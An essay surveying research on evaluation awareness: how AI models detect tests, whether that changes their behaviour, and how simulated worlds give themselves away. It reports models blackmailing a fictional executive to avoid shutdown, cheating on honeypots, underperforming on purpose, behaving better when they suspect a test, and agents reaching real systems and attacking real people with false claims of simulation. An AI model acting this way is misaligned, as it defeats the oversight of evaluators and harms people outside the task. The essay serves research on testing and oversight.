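There is strong evidence that models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and agent runs came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). The score was the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

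A model that ranks records well can still mistake many records of real use for tests. In a separate comparison of six models, Li and colleagues found that the models labelled records of real use as tests about half the time. The rate also depended on which model had written the replies. The six models labelled 41% of real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as tests, and 60% of those with a Gemini model.

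It is harder to measure how often a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested. Researchers usually look for statements such as "this may be a test" in its written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing this down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested unprompted 11.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had declined.

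Reading a model's internal activity hasn't provided a reliable way to tell whether it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found patterns inside six open models that distinguished test prompts from real ones, but these barely correlated with what the models wrote about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity.

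Comparing runs in which a model happens to suspect a test with runs in which it doesn't is not enough to show that awareness changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, but an obviously dangerous request could also make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. In one run, a model reasoned that the right response to a simulated test might be to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

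### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known simulated office in this debate comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). An agent managing email at a fictional company reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. The study tested whether the agent would use the affair to blackmail him. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

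The researchers then told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The scenario was the same in every run, so differences in how dangerous the scenarios were can't explain the gap. But the model's statement and its decision came from the same reasoning, and either could have influenced the other. The instruction also raised a question that the model might not have considered otherwise.

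Later work on Google's Gemini models found that suspecting a test can instead make a model behave worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who found that recognising an artificial scenario didn't reliably improve Gemini's behaviour. Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle or a test of skill, and in one run it reasoned that "the 'solution' to this puzzle is undeniably blackmailing Kyle". The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on whether the model expects to be graded on good conduct, which may lead it to refuse to blackmail anyone, or on solving the puzzle, which may lead it to treat blackmail as the answer.

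In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and also found that describing a harmful request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. This appears to conflict with their warning that tests make models look safer than they are. Only 21 of the 140 framing effects on one set of harmful requests were statistically significant. If they used the usual 5% threshold, about seven would be expected by chance.

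Some experiments have directly changed a model's belief about whether it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often in staged scenarios. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. An effect found in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model would show it.

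### Claude Mythos 5.2

In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This is evidence that the model raises the question unprompted, but it doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested or whether it then behaved differently.

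The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside a rate for real use. Donnelly and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B, an ordinary open model, voiced suspicion about the purpose of its task in 13.5% of runs of the blackmail study's scenarios and in 9.5% of conversations with real users, although some of those users may have been testing the model. A model that suspects a test about as often in real use as in actual tests may behave the same way in both.

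Anthropic's assessment comes closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the method. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness was connected to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

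cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. This is a serious gap, because the 43% could include both a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test and one that becomes reckless. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the effect. Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a test. If the runs are independent, its true rate of misconduct could be up to 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The limit rises if the runs affected by awareness don't count as evidence:

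| Runs that count as evidence | Number of runs | Highest plausible rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 3% |
| Those in which awareness didn't shape a choice, at the 43% rate | 57 | 5% |
| Those in which the model never considered the question, at the 96% rate | 4 | 53% |

The last row is too pessimistic, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. But it explains why an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model in a case Heidari and colleagues describe. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable.

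A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives more direct evidence of a change in behaviour. It used a *honeypot*, a task built to tempt a model to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result probably applies to both.

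This is better evidence of cause and effect than the robot study because only one sentence changed. But it comes from one environment, and Fable 5.2 may have taken the sentence as a hint to behave well. peralice calls the work very tentative. In a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws. This is what one would expect if Fable 5.2 recognises staged temptations, though a single programming task can't establish that it does.

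According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested.

### What gives a simulated world away

Long simulations give an agent many chances to notice something odd. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents look after a crew. Early on, the agents worked out that it was a simulation. Equipment readings were zero because the plant had never run, people had placeholder names, and the dates and the clock were unrealistic. The designers then ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agents' first shift, used realistic dates, and made each tool call advance the clock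 slightly.

The researchers analysed 672 episodes after the changes. Only three of the agents' reports used the word "simulation" or a related word, and in none of the three did the agent claim to be in one. But the agents' reasoning did not match their reports, so the changes may have removed the comments without removing the suspicion. The designers also fixed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell which fix mattered. A controlled experiment would run the same world with and without a single cue, such as the placeholder names, and compare what the agents suspect and what they do.

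Fixing one sign of a simulation can introduce another. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, some agents suspected a simulation mainly because the clock advanced with each tool call, but they never treated the people, the data or the situation as invented. This matters for tests of conduct because an agent that finds the clock strange but believes its colleagues are real still has a reason not to harm them.

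StuLife's campus has several features that could show an agent it is being tested. Time passes only between tasks, emails never get a reply, and exactly one library seat meets every requirement. The lectures also teach absurd rules, which keep models from relying on general knowledge but can make the test easier to recognise.

Simulated people may be just as revealing. To detect tests, Li and colleagues checked, among other things, whether the phrasing seemed spontaneous and informal. By that standard, the simulated customers who write politely and in full sentences are a clue. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) adds that inconsistent data and tool responses can expose a test, which is another reason to let code keep the records of a simulated world.

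Tests of agents may be easier to recognise than tests of conversation. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the best scores for telling tests from real use were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent runs. In *SayDo*, however, models wrote that they suspected a test in 19% of tasks that needed a single reply and 6% of those in which they controlled a robot step by step. These results don't contradict each other, because Needham and colleagues asked the models about tests, while *SayDo* recorded what they wrote unprompted. During a long task, an agent may not consider whether it is being tested unless it is asked.

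### What an agent can do and what it chooses to do

An agent's awareness that it is being tested undermines conclusions about what it chooses to do more than conclusions about what it can do. Suppose an agent in a simulated office has to file an expense report and finds a colleague's password. Filing the report correctly shows that it can do so, whether or not it thinks the office is real. But if it leaves the password alone, it may have done so only because it suspected a trap.

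Models also seem to notice safety evaluations, the more vulnerable kind of test, more easily than tests of ability, according to earlier work cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026). One of the main disagreements among the 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* was whether honeypots, or staged temptations, give meaningful evidence of misalignment.

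An agent that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 answers from models that did worse after their prompts led them to think about being evaluated. In 99.3% of cases, the model openly reasoned about the evaluation, and replacing that reasoning restored the correct answer, so the model could have answered correctly. The prompts were designed to produce this behaviour, so the experiment shows that deliberate underperformance is possible, but not that it is common in ordinary tests. Still, a low score in a simulated office is weaker evidence of inability if the agent had a reason to fail.

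High scores can mislead too. Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test of ability may use that knowledge to cheat. It could look for what the checking program accepts instead of doing the work, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it would perform in a real office, where no such program exists.

Many office tasks also measure ability and choice together. An agent that suspects it is being graded might check its calendar more carefully, ask for approval more often or persist longer with a dull task. This suspicion is more likely to affect initiative scores than scores for finding a route or filling in a form. It could make stops like GPT-6.1 Sol's in AutoBuddy-Bench more or less frequent. The simulated vending businesses that coordinated their prices raise a similar problem, because they are a warning about real shops only if the models would do the same outside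 what looks like a game.

### When an agent in a test affects the real world

An agent can also mistake a real task for a test. If tests are rare, even an agent that detects them well will often make this mistake. Suppose an agent flags 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks as tests, and one task in 100 is a test. Out of 1,000 tasks, it will flag nine tests and 99 real tasks, so about 92% of the tasks it flags will be real.

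Test designers sometimes unintentionally mislead an agent about whether its actions can affect real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic notified those affected, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

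AISI had a different kind of incident in July 2026, during a test of Mythos 5. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work.

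In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain its behaviour, and its claims about simulation may have been partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

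Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases from more ordinary work, in which Claude took actions its developers hadn't intended on real websites and systems, such as submitting a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the conduct much less serious than in the four cybersecurity incidents. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

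According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, the main cause was "persistence" rather than a mistaken belief about being tested. In most cases, Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic also thinks that clearer instructions about permitted targets and actions might have prevented some of the failures. But real users give unclear instructions every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and automatic safeguards. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate.

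Switching off the internet makes a test safer but may make it easier for the agent to recognise. A closed copy of the necessary websites would partly avoid this trade-off if it responded as the real sites do. The four cybersecurity incidents show that designers can't rely on telling the agent that its world is closed.
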